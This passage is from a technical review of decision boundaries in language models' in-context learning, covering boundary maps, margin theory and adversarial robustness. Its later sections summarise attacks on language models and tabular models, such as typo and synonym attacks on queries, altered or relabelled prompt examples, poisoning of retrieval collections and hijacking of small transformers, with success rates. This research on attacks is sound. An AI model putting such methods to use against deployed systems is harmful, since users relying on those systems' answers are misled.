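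Mayne and colleagues checked whether the boundary was simply unstable. They wrote 50 versions of the income prompt and had Llama 3.3 70B label the whole dataset with each one. The predictions changed only in a narrow band along the boundary, and 91.4% of the failed suggestions failed under all 50.

When the prompt was reworded, the boundary moved much less than the boundaries in Zhao and colleagues' work did when they reordered examples and swapped labels. Questions about income have meaningful answers, and the prompt has no examples to reorder, so the model's answers are less likely to change with the wording.

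Poor arithmetic explains some of the failures but not all of them. In a multiple-choice test, the models without extended reasoning picked the closest of four points only 58% to 72% of the time. The reasoning models got at least 98% right, yet their minimal suggestions weren't reliable either.

The models may not have been trying to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found that the model compared distances correctly but treated the prediction as coming from an outside system. Explicitly telling the model to predict its own behaviour raised validity on the house data only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

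Small edits rarely succeeded, which is weak evidence that these boundaries aren't covered in islands of the opposite label. If such islands were everywhere, more of the edits should have landed on one by accident. Measuring how often neighbouring points disagree in the complete maps could settle the question. Two of the three maps cover four features, which is possible because each feature takes only a few values. The house data, for example, need only 20 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 1,600 queries.

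Claude's stated rules in the two-dimensional tasks often failed to match the data, and these results are consistent with that. Even with four features, a model's description of its decision boundary can't replace a map of it, and there is little reason to expect better descriptions with forty features.

### A surface for whole answers

The methods so far all need a short list of labels. Liang and colleagues define a decision potential that also applies to ordinary text generation. It is the squared gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely answers. The potentials of many prompts form a surface, which is zero where the top two answers tie.

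Liang and colleagues estimate a prompt's potential by drawing K random answers from the model, calculating the exact log-probability of each, and using the two most probable in the sample.

Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes." 40% of the time, "Yes, it is." 30% of the time and "No." 10% of the time, with rarer answers making up the rest. The true potential is

(ln 0.40 − ln 0.30)² = 0.29² = 0.08

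If both of the top answers appear in the sample, the estimate is exactly right, because their probabilities are calculated, not counted from the sample. With K = 10, the chance of missing "Yes." is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, and the chance of missing "Yes, it is." is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, so the estimate is exact at least 96.6% of the time. If "Yes, it is." is missing but the other two answers appear, the estimate becomes (ln 0.40 − ln 0.10)², or 1.92, which makes the top two probabilities look much further apart than they are.

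Long answers are much harder to sample. If the most likely answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 38,000. Even a set of 10,000 samples would miss it 77% of the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the potential one token at a time for long answers.

The two answers in the example, "Yes." and "Yes, it is.", mean the same thing, but the method counts a tie between them as a decision boundary. Liang and colleagues measured the edit distance between the top two answers as a share of their length. It averaged 15% for potentials below 0.1 and 32% for potentials below 10, so answers closer to a tie were, on average, more similar in wording. Many of these boundaries may therefore separate two wordings of one answer. In this comparison, Liang and colleagues describe the lowest potentials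 as the most confident, which reverses their own definition.

#### How large the errors are

Liang and colleagues report that with K = 10,000, the error in the potential is below 64 with 90% confidence and below 256 with 99% confidence. Because the potential is a squared gap, an error of 64 matters most near the boundary. At a true tie, where the potential is 0, an estimate of 64 would imply a gap of 8 natural-log units, making one answer look about 3,000 (e⁸) times as likely as the other. The same error would change a true gap of 20 only to about 18 or 22.

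Most errors may be much smaller than 64, since 64 is the upper limit, not the average. But the researchers measured the errors against an estimate with K = 20,000, because they couldn't obtain the true surface. If both sample sizes miss the same likely answer, the comparison won't show the omission.

The theory is only partly reassuring. The paper's main error bound applies Hoeffding's inequality, a result about averages, to the highest log-probability in a sample, but the inequality doesn't apply to a maximum. Another theorem in the paper avoids this problem by calculating the probability that the sample contains both the top answer and a close runner-up, as in the example above. This theorem gives a strong guarantee for short answers and almost none for long ones.

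#### Smoother surfaces after alignment

Liang and colleagues used the method to compare models before and after alignment, further training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. On a standard set of harmful requests, the aligned models' surfaces looked much smoother and flatter. The researchers interpret the broad low areas as a strong preference for refusing.

That interpretation is plausible, but the potential doesn't measure it. A potential near zero means that the top two answers are nearly tied. If both are refusals in slightly different words, the model is certain to refuse. If only one is a refusal, the model is near the boundary between refusing and complying. Telling these cases apart requires reading the answers.

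Like Zhao and colleagues, they also judged smoothness from plots, which are less precise than the two-dimensional maps. The alignment comparison used 2,500 samples (K). The main bound is inversely proportional to the square root of K, so by the paper's theory the error could be about twice as large as with 10,000 samples.

Flattening the prompts onto a plane affects how smooth the surface is, because it determines which prompts end up next to each other. Liang and colleagues correctly point out that it doesn't affect the surface's height, since they calculate each prompt's potential from its full text. Some of the paper's other plots also interpolate between prompts, which makes a surface look smoother or more jagged depending on the formula. If the alignment plots do too, part of the surface they show is interpolated rather than measured.

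The same approach suggests that training can also roughen a surface. Liang and colleagues studied unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular material, in this case a Harry Potter book. A crude method left the surface jagged across prompts that had nothing to do with the book. Training on ordinary text at the same time reduced the damage. These plots have the same weaknesses, though a collapse of the whole surface is easier to see than a moderate difference in smoothness.

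Paraphrases would be a better test of smoothness in text. A researcher could write ten versions of each request, check that they mean the same thing, and measure how much the potential varies among them and how often the model's answer changes in substance. Every point would then be a sentence that someone might type, and neighbouring points would be close in meaning, wherever they fell on a plot.

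## Whether a rough boundary makes a model easier to attack

Zhao and colleagues questioned the reliability of language models because the models' fragmented maps suggested that small changes to the input could change the label. The same argument seems to apply to deliberate attacks. A rough boundary passes close to many inputs, so a small change is enough to give any of those inputs a different label. An attacker who can make small changes should therefore find a rough boundary easier to exploit.

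The argument is incomplete because a rough boundary passes close to many inputs only if it is rough where the inputs are, and even a perfectly smooth boundary can pass close to many inputs.

### Margin

The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point that the model labels differently:

margin(x) = the smallest ‖r‖ for which f(x + r) ≠ f(x)

Here f(x) is the model's label for the input x, r is a change to the input, and ‖r‖ is the length of that change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature.

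Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, call this distance the robustness radius. A large radius can't be the only goal, because a model that gives every input the same label has an infinite radius everywhere. By this measure, Llama 3 8B was perfectly robust when it answered class 1 for every query point. Wang and colleagues therefore also define astuteness, the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly and with a robustness radius of at least r.

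The margin measures the worst case, in which an attacker finds the most damaging direction. Noise and measurement errors push an input in a random direction, and usually have to push it much further to change the label. A model can therefore be robust to random changes and still fail under tiny deliberate ones.

An input also counts as adversarial only if the model misclassifies it. If a change moves the input across the true boundary, the correct label changes too, and the model is right to change its answer.

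### How islands help an attacker

Take the 50 by 50 map with 60 single-cell islands, but now scatter the islands at random, so that each cell has a 2.4% chance of being one. Start from a correctly labelled cell well away from the main boundary. A random move to one of the eight surrounding cells lands on an island 2.4% of the time. An attacker who can check all eight cells succeeds if any of them is an island, which has a probability of

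1 − 0.976⁸ = 18%

An attacker who can move up to two steps has 24 cells to check, and the probability rises to 44%. The islands rarely cause errors by accident, but searching nearby cells gives an attacker many more chances to find one.

The gap between the attacker's chance and that of a random move widens with more features. A cell has 26 neighbours in three dimensions and 242 in five, so the attacker's chance rises to 47% in three and 99.7% in five, while a random move still lands on an island 2.4% of the time. This calculation assumes the islands are independent, which is less realistic in many dimensions because a model's errors at neighbouring points are often related. Checking every neighbour also takes much more work, since a cell has 59,048 of them with ten features.

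The kind of roughness also matters. The table gives the share of cells that are near a cell with the other label, and this share includes cells next to the correct boundary.

| Map on a 50 by 50 grid | Neighbour disagreement rate | Other label within one step | Other label within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight edge | 1.0% | 4% | 8% |
| Straight edge plus 60 random islands | about 5.6% | about 22% | about 48% |
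| Comb-shaped edge | 6.0% | 14% | 18% |

The comb has a slightly higher disagreement rate than the islands, but its roughness is all in one strip. The islands are scattered, so they leave much more of the map open to attack.

The islands may not expose many actual inputs, though. In the earlier two-cluster example, the discs held about 86% of the test points. If all 60 islands lay outside those discs, an attacker limited to one step could reach an island from only about 4% of the inputs.

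Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, prove a general version of this point. Let E₀ be a classifier's ordinary excess error, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible classifier. Let B be the probability that an input has a differently labelled point within the attack radius. Let E be the error under attack, minus the same best possible ordinary error. Then for every classifier and every distribution of inputs,

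½(E₀ + B) ≤ E ≤ E₀ + B

At a given level of ordinary accuracy, the shape of the boundary therefore affects how easy the model is to attack only through the share of inputs close to the boundary, to within a factor of two. Roughness can increase that share, as can anything else that brings the boundary near the data. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) similarly treats the volume around the boundary as the quantity a robust learner must keep small.

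The same theory explains why smoothing can help even when an island is real. Suppose the correct labels include a narrow strip of Foo inside a Bar region. A classifier that keeps the strip gives an attacker two more edges to exploit, while one that erases it mislabels the strip. In the one-dimensional case that Zhang and colleagues analyse, ignoring constants, keeping a strip of width h adds error of about r, the attack radius, and erasing it adds about h^(β+1), where β describes how the probability of a label moves away from 50% as one enters the strip. If β is 1, erasing adds less error for strips narrower than about √r. The classifier that does best under attack may therefore have a smoother boundary than the correct one.

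They also tested this in a simulation with 400 training points, choosing the amount of smoothing by either ordinary error or error under attack. As the attack radius grew, the second method's advantage under attack increased, and it lost only a little ordinary accuracy. This is fairly good evidence for smoothing when the inputs have few features, as in the 2024 maps.

### A flat boundary that is easy to attack

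Suppose a classifier has 1,000 features. It multiplies each feature by a weight of plus or minus 1 and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means Foo and a negative score means Bar, so the boundary is flat, with one region on each side.

An attacker can move an input with a score of 50 to the boundary by changing each of its 1,000 features by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the score, since 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. If each feature instead moves up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score moves by about 0.05 × √1,000 = 1.6 (one standard deviation). A random change of this size has practically no chance of flipping the label.

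If the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of about 32. Around 89% of inputs are then closer to the boundary than an input with a score of 50, so changes of 0.05 or less per feature could flip their classification.

A two-dimensional map would not show this. Suppose we vary two of the features and hold the other 998 fixed. Both features would have to move by 25 to bring the score to zero, so a map covering three standard deviations either way would show a single colour. The nearest boundary within that plane is 35 units away, but the true margin is only 1.6.

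Maps of real networks can mislead in the same way. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows several slices through an image classifier's decision boundary near one image. The boundary looks highly curved in some slices, flat in another, and very far from the image in a slice along two random directions.

The 2024 tasks don't have this problem, because they have only two features and the map covers the whole input space. One can measure each test point's margin directly as its distance to the nearest cell of the other colour. Comparing these margins with those of a support vector machine on the same task would show how much the roughness matters for small changes, without new grid queries.

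Smoothness is therefore not sufficient for robustness, since the flat boundary is as smooth as possible and still easy to attack. Nor is it necessary, because islands harm only nearby inputs, and a jagged boundary in a wide, empty gap between two clusters would leave every input with a large margin. A robust model must have no islands near its correctly labelled inputs, but this is a much weaker requirement than a smooth boundary.

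### The theory from image classifiers

Most of the theory behind these examples dates from the 2010s and concerns image classifiers. Researchers had found that changes too small to see could make accurate networks mislabel photographs, and some suspected that the networks' extreme nonlinearity was the cause.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for nearly the opposite explanation, that neural networks behave linearly enough to share a weakness of linear models. If a linear model has n weights with an average size of m, changing every feature by ε in the worst direction moves the score by εmn. This total grows with the number of features, even though no single feature changes by more than ε.

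Their clearest evidence came from logistic regression, which has a flat boundary. The model they trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. When they changed each pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read such images easily. Training a neural network with random changes to the pixels helped little. It mislabelled 86.2% of adversarial images, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training. Training on adversarial images reduced the rate to 17.9%.

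The linear explanation is still disputed for deep networks. Many of these networks are made up of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different pieces. It also found more changes of piece in the adversarial direction than in random ones, and concluded that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. This is good evidence against exact linearity, but a network made of many small linear pieces can still be close to linear overall. The result doesn't affect the logistic regression example, which shows that a flat boundary is enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

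#### Random noise and curvature

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much larger a random change to an input has to be than a worst-case one to cross the decision boundary. For a flat boundary and d features, a change in a random direction has to be about √d times the margin. If an attacker can choose the best change within m random directions, the factor is about √(d/m).

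With 1,000 features, a random change has to be about 32 times as long as the worst-case one, while an attacker limited to ten random directions needs a change only ten times as long. The formula also predicts that on a map of a random plane, where m = 2, the boundary appears about 22 times further away than it is, which matches the 35 units and 1.6 units in the example. With only two features, the factor for a random direction is √2, so a flat boundary gives an attacker little advantage over chance.

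For curved boundaries, their theorem requires the curvature to be small compared with the margin. They define curvature as 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary at its tightest point. For random directions and two features, the theorem requires curvature times margin to be at most 0.1. A round island one grid step wide has a curvature of 2 per step. For an input one step away, the product is therefore 2, which is twenty times the limit. The theorem doesn't apply to such fragmented maps, where the gap between random changes and worst-case changes depends on how the islands are arranged.

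The theory's predictions for the image networks tested were within 10% of the average measured distances, even when the attacker could use only 1% of the dimensions. This suggests that the boundaries near ordinary photographs were close to flat. The networks were still very easy to attack.

Even a low error rate under noise can mean that an error lies close to the input. Suppose a classifier has a flat boundary and mislabels 2.4% of the copies of an input with Gaussian noise added, the same rate as in the island example. The boundary must then be about two standard deviations of the noise from the input. With 1,000 features, a typical noisy copy is about 32 standard deviations away, or 16 times as far as the nearest error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) connects error rates under noise to the distance of the nearest error in image classifiers.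 It reports that some models trained on noisy images still made many errors around most test images.

#### Later measurements

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundaries of image networks in up to 50 dimensions. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the smallest change that altered the label, then for the smallest one at right angles to it, and so on. The distances grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. They conclude that the boundary is close to the image across a large, continuous subspace, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial images lie in isolated pockets.

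Image classifiers also provide the best evidence for a link between smoothness and robustness. Adversarial training (training on attacked images) moved the boundary further from the images and made it flatter. Classifiers with more curved boundaries also tended to be more vulnerable. However, the training changed distance and curvature together, so this doesn't show that flattening a boundary would by itself move it further from the images. The measured boundaries were also curved surfaces, which are quite different from the specks in the language models' maps.

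An attacker's success depends partly on whether the altered input has to be realistic. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) reports adversarial errors almost everywhere on a controlled image task. When changes had to keep the image on the data manifold, the surface formed by realistic inputs, the errors fell by 90%, and most of the remaining errors were near the true boundary.

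When Garnelo and Czarnecki spread two-dimensional tasks over 64 columns, every genuine row still lay on a plane. A map of that plane would show the model's answers for all genuine rows, but an attacker who could edit the columns separately could create rows off the plane, which the map wouldn't cover.

### The robustness of nearest neighbours

Nearest neighbours is a useful comparison because language models resemble distance-based classifiers on some two-dimensional tasks. Its margins are also easy to bound. If the nearest example with the predicted label is at distance a and the nearest example with another label is at distance b, then for one-nearest-neighbour

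margin ≥ (b − a)/2

because moving the input by some distance changes a and b by at most that distance each. In the five-example prompt from the start, a query at (70, 60) is 6.1 from the nearest Bar and 28.2 from the nearest Foo. Its margin is therefore at least 11, even though the boundary has sharp corners.

The bound is useful only when examples with different labels are far apart. Wang and colleagues prove that with noisy labels and a fixed k, the margin of k-nearest-neighbours shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows. As the examples get denser, any small area around the input eventually contains many separate groups of k neighbours. With enough groups, one will be all Foo and another all Bar, so k-nearest-neighbours predicts both labels within a tiny distance of the input.

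If 10% of labels are wrong at random, adding examples shrinks the margins of one-nearest-neighbour towards zero, while its accuracy approaches 82%, compared with 90% for the best possible classifier. Adding examples to a prompt could therefore make a model that copies the nearest label easier to attack.

In theory, a larger k solves the problem. If k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), where d is the number of features and n the number of examples, the robustness of nearest neighbours approaches that of the best possible classifier. For two features and 128 examples, this expression is about 35, while the 2024 baseline used a k of 5. The theorem leaves out a constant factor and concerns very large samples, so 35 is only a rough guide.

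Wang and colleagues also propose a less demanding remedy: remove examples until those with different labels are at least a chosen distance apart, then use one-nearest-neighbour. On a two-dimensional half-moon task with 2,000 training points, this method did better than ordinary one-nearest-neighbour at every attack size. In a later comparison by Zhang and colleagues on breast cancer data with three features, the method's average error over 17 attack sizes was 9.6%, against 6.8% for an adversarially trained neural network and 6.4% for their own method.

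A jagged boundary can be harder to attack than a smoother one. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, for example, can be surprisingly robust in many dimensions. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy on handwritten digits under changes that left a network trained for robustness with 0%. Attacks designed for nearest neighbours did cause errors, but the altered digits began to look like the digit the attacker was aiming for. According to *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), Khoury and Hadfield-Menell explain this robustness by the shape of the Voronoi cells, which extend away from the data manifold in the directions that adversarial inputs are thought to exploit.

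Claude Opus 4.6's two-dimensional maps largely agree with those of one-nearest-neighbour, but that does not show that it shares this robustness. One extra one-cell island on a 20 by 20 map lowers the agreement by only 0.25 percentage points, yet it can reduce the margin of the surrounding inputs to a single step.

### When the input is text

The theory so far assumes that an input can change by any amount in any direction, but an attacker editing text has to replace, add or remove whole characters or words. Text also has no built-in threshold for what counts as a small change. Goodfellow and colleagues could define one for images by the precision of the pixels, since a digital image often discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range.

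The number of edits is a poor measure of how small a change is. Adding "not" to a film review can reverse its meaning, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning. Numbers written as text have the same problem, since changing one digit can change the value greatly.

For text, a "small" change therefore has to mean a small change in meaning. Wang and colleagues note that their analysis can be extended to other measures of distance, but applying it to text this way requires a measure that reflects meaning. A simpler approach is to list the versions of a text that a careful reader would accept as equivalent, and count an attack as successful if the model labels any of them differently from the original.

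A model that withstands most random changes can still fail under worst-case ones. Suppose a model gives a review a score of 3.9, where any score above zero means "positive". Ten of the review's words each have two acceptable synonyms, one that lowers the score by 0.5 and one that raises it by 0.5. Keeping or replacing each word gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions of the review. Only 66 of them score below zero, so a randomly chosen version flips the label about once in 900 tries.

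An attacker who can see the scores needs far fewer attempts. Testing each synonym separately takes 20 queries, and combining any eight of the synonyms that lower the score flips the label. This example has no islands because the effects of the words add up, as they do in the flat example with 1,000 features. In a real model the effects of words interact, so the attacker might need a longer search, or might find a single substitution that flips the label.

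Checking that an altered text has kept its meaning is harder than measuring a change to a pixel. Ten synonyms may each be acceptable on their own but change the tone together. If they make a review less positive, the model may be right to change its answer. A fair test of robustness therefore needs people to label the altered texts without seeing the model's answers.

A margin also accounts only for changes to the query, but the prompt contains the examples too. An attacker who can edit the examples can move the boundary, and a large margin under the original prompt doesn't guarantee protection against this.

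## What attacks on in-context learning have found

Some attacks on in-context learning change the query, while others leave it alone and move the boundary by changing the examples.

In the five-example prompt from the start, an attacker who can edit only the query (70, 60) has to move it at least 11 units to change the one-nearest-neighbour answer from Bar to Foo. An attacker who can edit the examples can instead relabel the closest one, the Bar at (71, 66), or move it about 22 units further from the query so that a Foo becomes the closest.

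Roughness directly affects only attacks that change the query, because islands shorten the distance the query has to move. Whether an attack on the examples succeeds depends on how much editing them changes the logit gap at the query. A map made from one fixed prompt doesn't show that change.

There is still an indirect link, because either kind of change can easily flip the label where the gap is small. If a map is speckled because the examples give only a weak signal, the model is probably easy to attack in both ways.

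### Changes to the query

In *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2024) attacked both queries and examples on Llama 2 7B, a model whose decision boundaries Zhao and colleagues had also mapped. Their six text datasets covered tasks such as classifying sentiment and question type. Three automatic methods altered the query with typos, synonyms or substitute words that fit the context.

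They define the success rate as the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes:

success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

With randomly chosen examples in the prompt, the three query attacks had an average success rate of 59%. On film reviews, the typo attack cut accuracy from 92.7% to about 58%.

In *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*, Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023) tested Codex, an OpenAI model, on turning questions into database queries. For each question and each of seven kinds of change, they generated 20 altered versions, kept the ten most similar to the original, and had a human expert choose the best to help ensure that the meaning stayed the same.

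With no examples in the prompt, Codex answered 57.1% of a set of geography questions correctly. Typos lowered its accuracy to 53.9%, but paraphrases lowered it to 31.9%. Zhuo and colleagues chose the altered questions for their similarity to the originals, so an attacker who selected for damage could probably lower accuracy further. The results show that a model can fail on rewording that a careful reader would accept, but the task isn't classification, so it has no decision regions to compare with the 2024 maps.

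### Changes to the examples

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of attacks on the examples in a prompt in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*. They made small changes to the examples' characters and words without changing the query. Each altered example had to stay close to its original, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between their embeddings. They tested GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, which are all now old models.

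With eight examples in the prompt, the attack flipped 97.7% of LLaMA-7B's correct answers on a dataset of encyclopedia topics. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the attack flipped all of the model's correct answers.

The RTE figure is less impressive than it looks because LLaMA-7B was only 61.8% accurate on this two-label task before the attack. It was therefore getting little useful information from the examples and the query. On film reviews, where it was 92.2% accurate before the attack, the attack succeeded 56.4% of the time.

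Each of these attacks was tailored to one known query. Wang and colleagues also looked for a single set of altered examples that would cause errors on queries the attacker had never seen. For LLaMA-7B with eight examples, this cut its accuracy by 72% on encyclopedia topics but only 10% on RTE. So an attack can succeed on every known query without doing much damage to the model's answers in general, and it is easier to change the decision boundary near one chosen query than to move it for all queries.

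The 2023 success rates also don't carry over well to other models. When Yu and colleagues used the same kind of attack on Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on 14% of RTE queries and 24% on average. The newer model was more accurate on RTE, at 73%, and the set-ups may have differed in other ways.

#### When the system retrieves its examples

When a system retrieves its examples automatically, attacks on the query are harder to separate from attacks on the examples, because an altered query may bring different examples into the prompt. An attacker who can write to the collection the system searches may also be able to affect the answers to other people's queries.

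Yu and colleagues compared randomly chosen prompt examples with those chosen by three retrieval methods. The table shows average attack success rates across the six datasets, so lower is better for the user.

| How the prompt's examples are chosen | Clean accuracy | Query attacks | Reworded examples | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 79.9% | 59.0% | 24.1% | 74.3% |
| By shared words (BM25) | 81.4% | 54.9% | 27.7% | 71.8% |
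| By embedding (SBERT) | 83.2% | 54.9% | 31.5% | 72.9% |
| By embedding (Instructor) | 82.6% | 54.1% | 31.3% | 72.6% |

Retrieval helped a little against query attacks. Yu and colleagues conclude that retrieval also makes models more vulnerable to altered examples, because the models rely too much on the retrieved texts. The table supports this for reworded examples but not for swapped labels, where attacks succeeded slightly less often with retrieval. Swapped labels should be the clearest test of over-reliance, since a model that copies the labels of similar texts would copy the wrong ones.

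Replacing half of the collection with unrelated texts had almost no effect. Random contamination is evidently much less harmful than deliberate changes.

They also tested a method with an explicit nearest-neighbour vote. It finds stored texts for which the model gave similar output probabilities, and combines their labels with the model's own prediction:

score = 0.8 × model's probability + 0.2 × share of neighbours with that label

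Attacks that reworded the examples succeeded 77% of the time against this method, compared with 24% against ordinary prompts. Yu and colleagues explain that rewording moves the examples and so changes which neighbours vote. But with two labels, a vote with a weight of 0.2 can overrule the model only if the model gives its preferred label a probability below 62.5%. Unless most predictions were that close, much of the attacks' success must have come from changing the model's own prediction. The result is therefore weak evidence that distance-based classification is fragile.

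### Small transformers with known boundaries

Researchers can write down the decision boundary of some small transformers trained only to learn from examples, which nobody can do for a large language model. These small models show that a perfectly smooth boundary doesn't protect against either kind of attack.

#### One altered example is enough

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studied regression, where the model predicts a number. Each prompt contained 40 examples with 20 features each, and the correct output was a weighted sum of the features. In an attack called hijacking, the attacker altered some of the examples to make the model give a particular wrong answer.

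Anwar and colleagues prove that changing one example can make their simplest model produce any prediction, at every stage of its training. The model has a single layer of linear attention, and earlier work had shown that its prediction is essentially an average with one term per example. Each term is proportional to that example's output. Suppose there are 40 terms that average 2, so they add up to 80. To change the prediction to −5, the attacker needs a sum of −200, and can get it by replacing a term of 2 with −278.

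The altered example would often be a clear outlier, but the model has no way to discount outliers. Ordinary least-squares regression has a similar weakness.

If we turned this model into a classifier by taking the sign of its output, its boundary would be flat, because the prediction is linear in the query. One bad example could still put any query on the wrong side, so a smooth boundary does not protect against attacks on the examples.

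Anwar and colleagues also attacked eight-layer transformers with the same design as GPT-2. Changing the features of one example was usually enough to bring the prediction close to the attacker's target, but attacks that changed only outputs generally had to alter several examples. Deeper models were not consistently more robust.

Attacks on one of the larger transformers often failed on another that differed only in its random starting weights. Attacks also transferred poorly between these transformers and least-squares regression, even though both predict well on ordinary inputs. Models that agree on normal data can therefore respond very differently to unusual prompts. This is another reason not to infer much about a model's robustness from how well it agrees with a Gaussian process on a grid of inputs.

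#### Two flat boundaries

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) considers the opposite case, in which the examples are clean and the attacker changes the query. The inputs come from two normally distributed clusters on opposite sides of the origin, and the attacker can move the query by up to a fixed distance in any direction.

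The best classifier for this task has a flat boundary, whether or not there is an attacker. What changes is the boundary's angle. If the features vary independently, the best weights are

- for clean queries: mean / variance
- for attacked queries: mean / (variance + τ)

where the mean is that of one cluster and the number τ grows with the attack distance.

Suppose the Foo cluster has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the first feature, and a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on the second. Suppose also that the Bar cluster is its mirror image and that the attacker can move a query by 0.5. Then τ is about 0.19.

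| Straight-line classifier | Weights on the two features | Error on clean queries | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean queries | 2 and 40 | about 4 in a million | 50% |
| Best for attacked queries | 1.7 and 2.0 | 0.7% | 4.6% |

The second feature is very reliable on clean queries because the clusters barely vary on it, so the first classifier depends on it almost entirely. But the clusters are also close together on that feature, so a move of 0.5 is enough to cross from one to the other. Both classifiers would look equally smooth on a map.

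Kumano proves that a linear transformer with enough layers can reach the lowest possible error under attack on every task in this family, using only clean examples in the prompt. The two-feature task above needs two layers. But the model must be trained on attacked queries. With standard training it falls short of this error, even with unlimited tasks and examples. Training on attacked queries can also lower accuracy on clean ones, and the robust model needs more examples in the prompt.

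These results concern linear attention and normally distributed data, so they can't predict the error rate of a real language model. But they do show that smoothness and robustness are different training goals. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 tasks to get correct labels on clean points, so the smoother boundaries that resulted may not be as robust as training could make them.

### Models built for tables

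TabPFN and similar models are the most useful real test, because they train specifically for in-context classification and are accurate on real data.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked the second version of TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL. They used three datasets: loan applications with 28 features, web addresses with 63, and intensive-care records with 186. The models received up to 10,000 labelled rows as examples, which the attacker could see but not change.

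The attacker also knew the models' weights and could move each query by a distance of up to 0.5, as long as the query stayed realistic (a salary couldn't be negative, for example). The table shows the percentage of positive cases that each model labelled correctly before and after the strongest attack. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, and STG is a neural network that learns which features to ignore.

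| Model | Loans | Web addresses | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, version 2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

So training for the task makes these models accurate but not robust. They were about as easy to attack as XGBoost and much easier than STG. If their boundaries are as smooth as those of the small transformers in the 2024 study, smoothness gave them little protection, but this is a guess because Djilani and colleagues did not measure roughness.

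Random forests kept more of their accuracy than TabPFN on two of the three datasets, although a forest's boundary is made of small right-angled steps. This seems to count against a simple link between roughness and vulnerability, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The full attack first follows the model's gradient, the direction in which its score changes fastest, and then tries a broader search. Tree-based models have no usable gradient, so the attack on them used only the search.

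The results depended heavily on the strength of the attack. On web addresses, TabICL labelled 82.9% of positive cases correctly after the gradient attack alone, but only 20.2% after the full attack. More search steps lowered the accuracy of both table models further on that dataset. An attack may therefore have a low success rate only because it was stopped too early.

#### Attacks that transfer between models

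Djilani and colleagues also tested whether inputs designed to fool one model would fool another. The result is a clue to whether the attacks relied on islands. The 2024 maps differed from model to model, so an attack that relied on one model's islands should usually fail on others.

On the loan data, inputs designed for a conventional neural network reduced TabPFN's accuracy on positive cases to 9.9%, almost as low as the direct attack did. Islands peculiar to TabPFN can't explain this result. On web addresses, the most damaging attack designed for another model left TabPFN at 62.5% accuracy, compared with about 25% for the direct attack, so much of its weakness on that data is specific to TabPFN. Islands are one possible reason, but a smooth boundary in a slightly different place from other models' boundaries would have the same effect.

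#### Altered examples in tables

Less evidence exists on attacks that alter the examples given to table models. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets under eight kinds of disturbance, some of which it describes as poisoning. One, called "hub poison", lowered TabPFN's mean score from 0.854 to 0.828 and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.782. These losses are smaller than those from the query attacks, but the two studies used different datasets and measures, so the comparison doesn't show that altering the examples is harder.

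### Whether examples can defend a model

Users of in-context learning can change the examples in the prompt much more easily than the model's weights. The studies suggest that adding more examples helps somewhat, and that the right kind of altered examples may help a lot.

#### More examples

Zhuo and colleagues tested how often Codex's correct answers to geography questions stayed correct when they altered the questions. Codex kept 75.7% of its correct answers with 5 examples in the prompt and 83.2% with 50. But its accuracy rose more on the original questions than on the altered ones, so the gap between the two grew from 13 to 18 percentage points.

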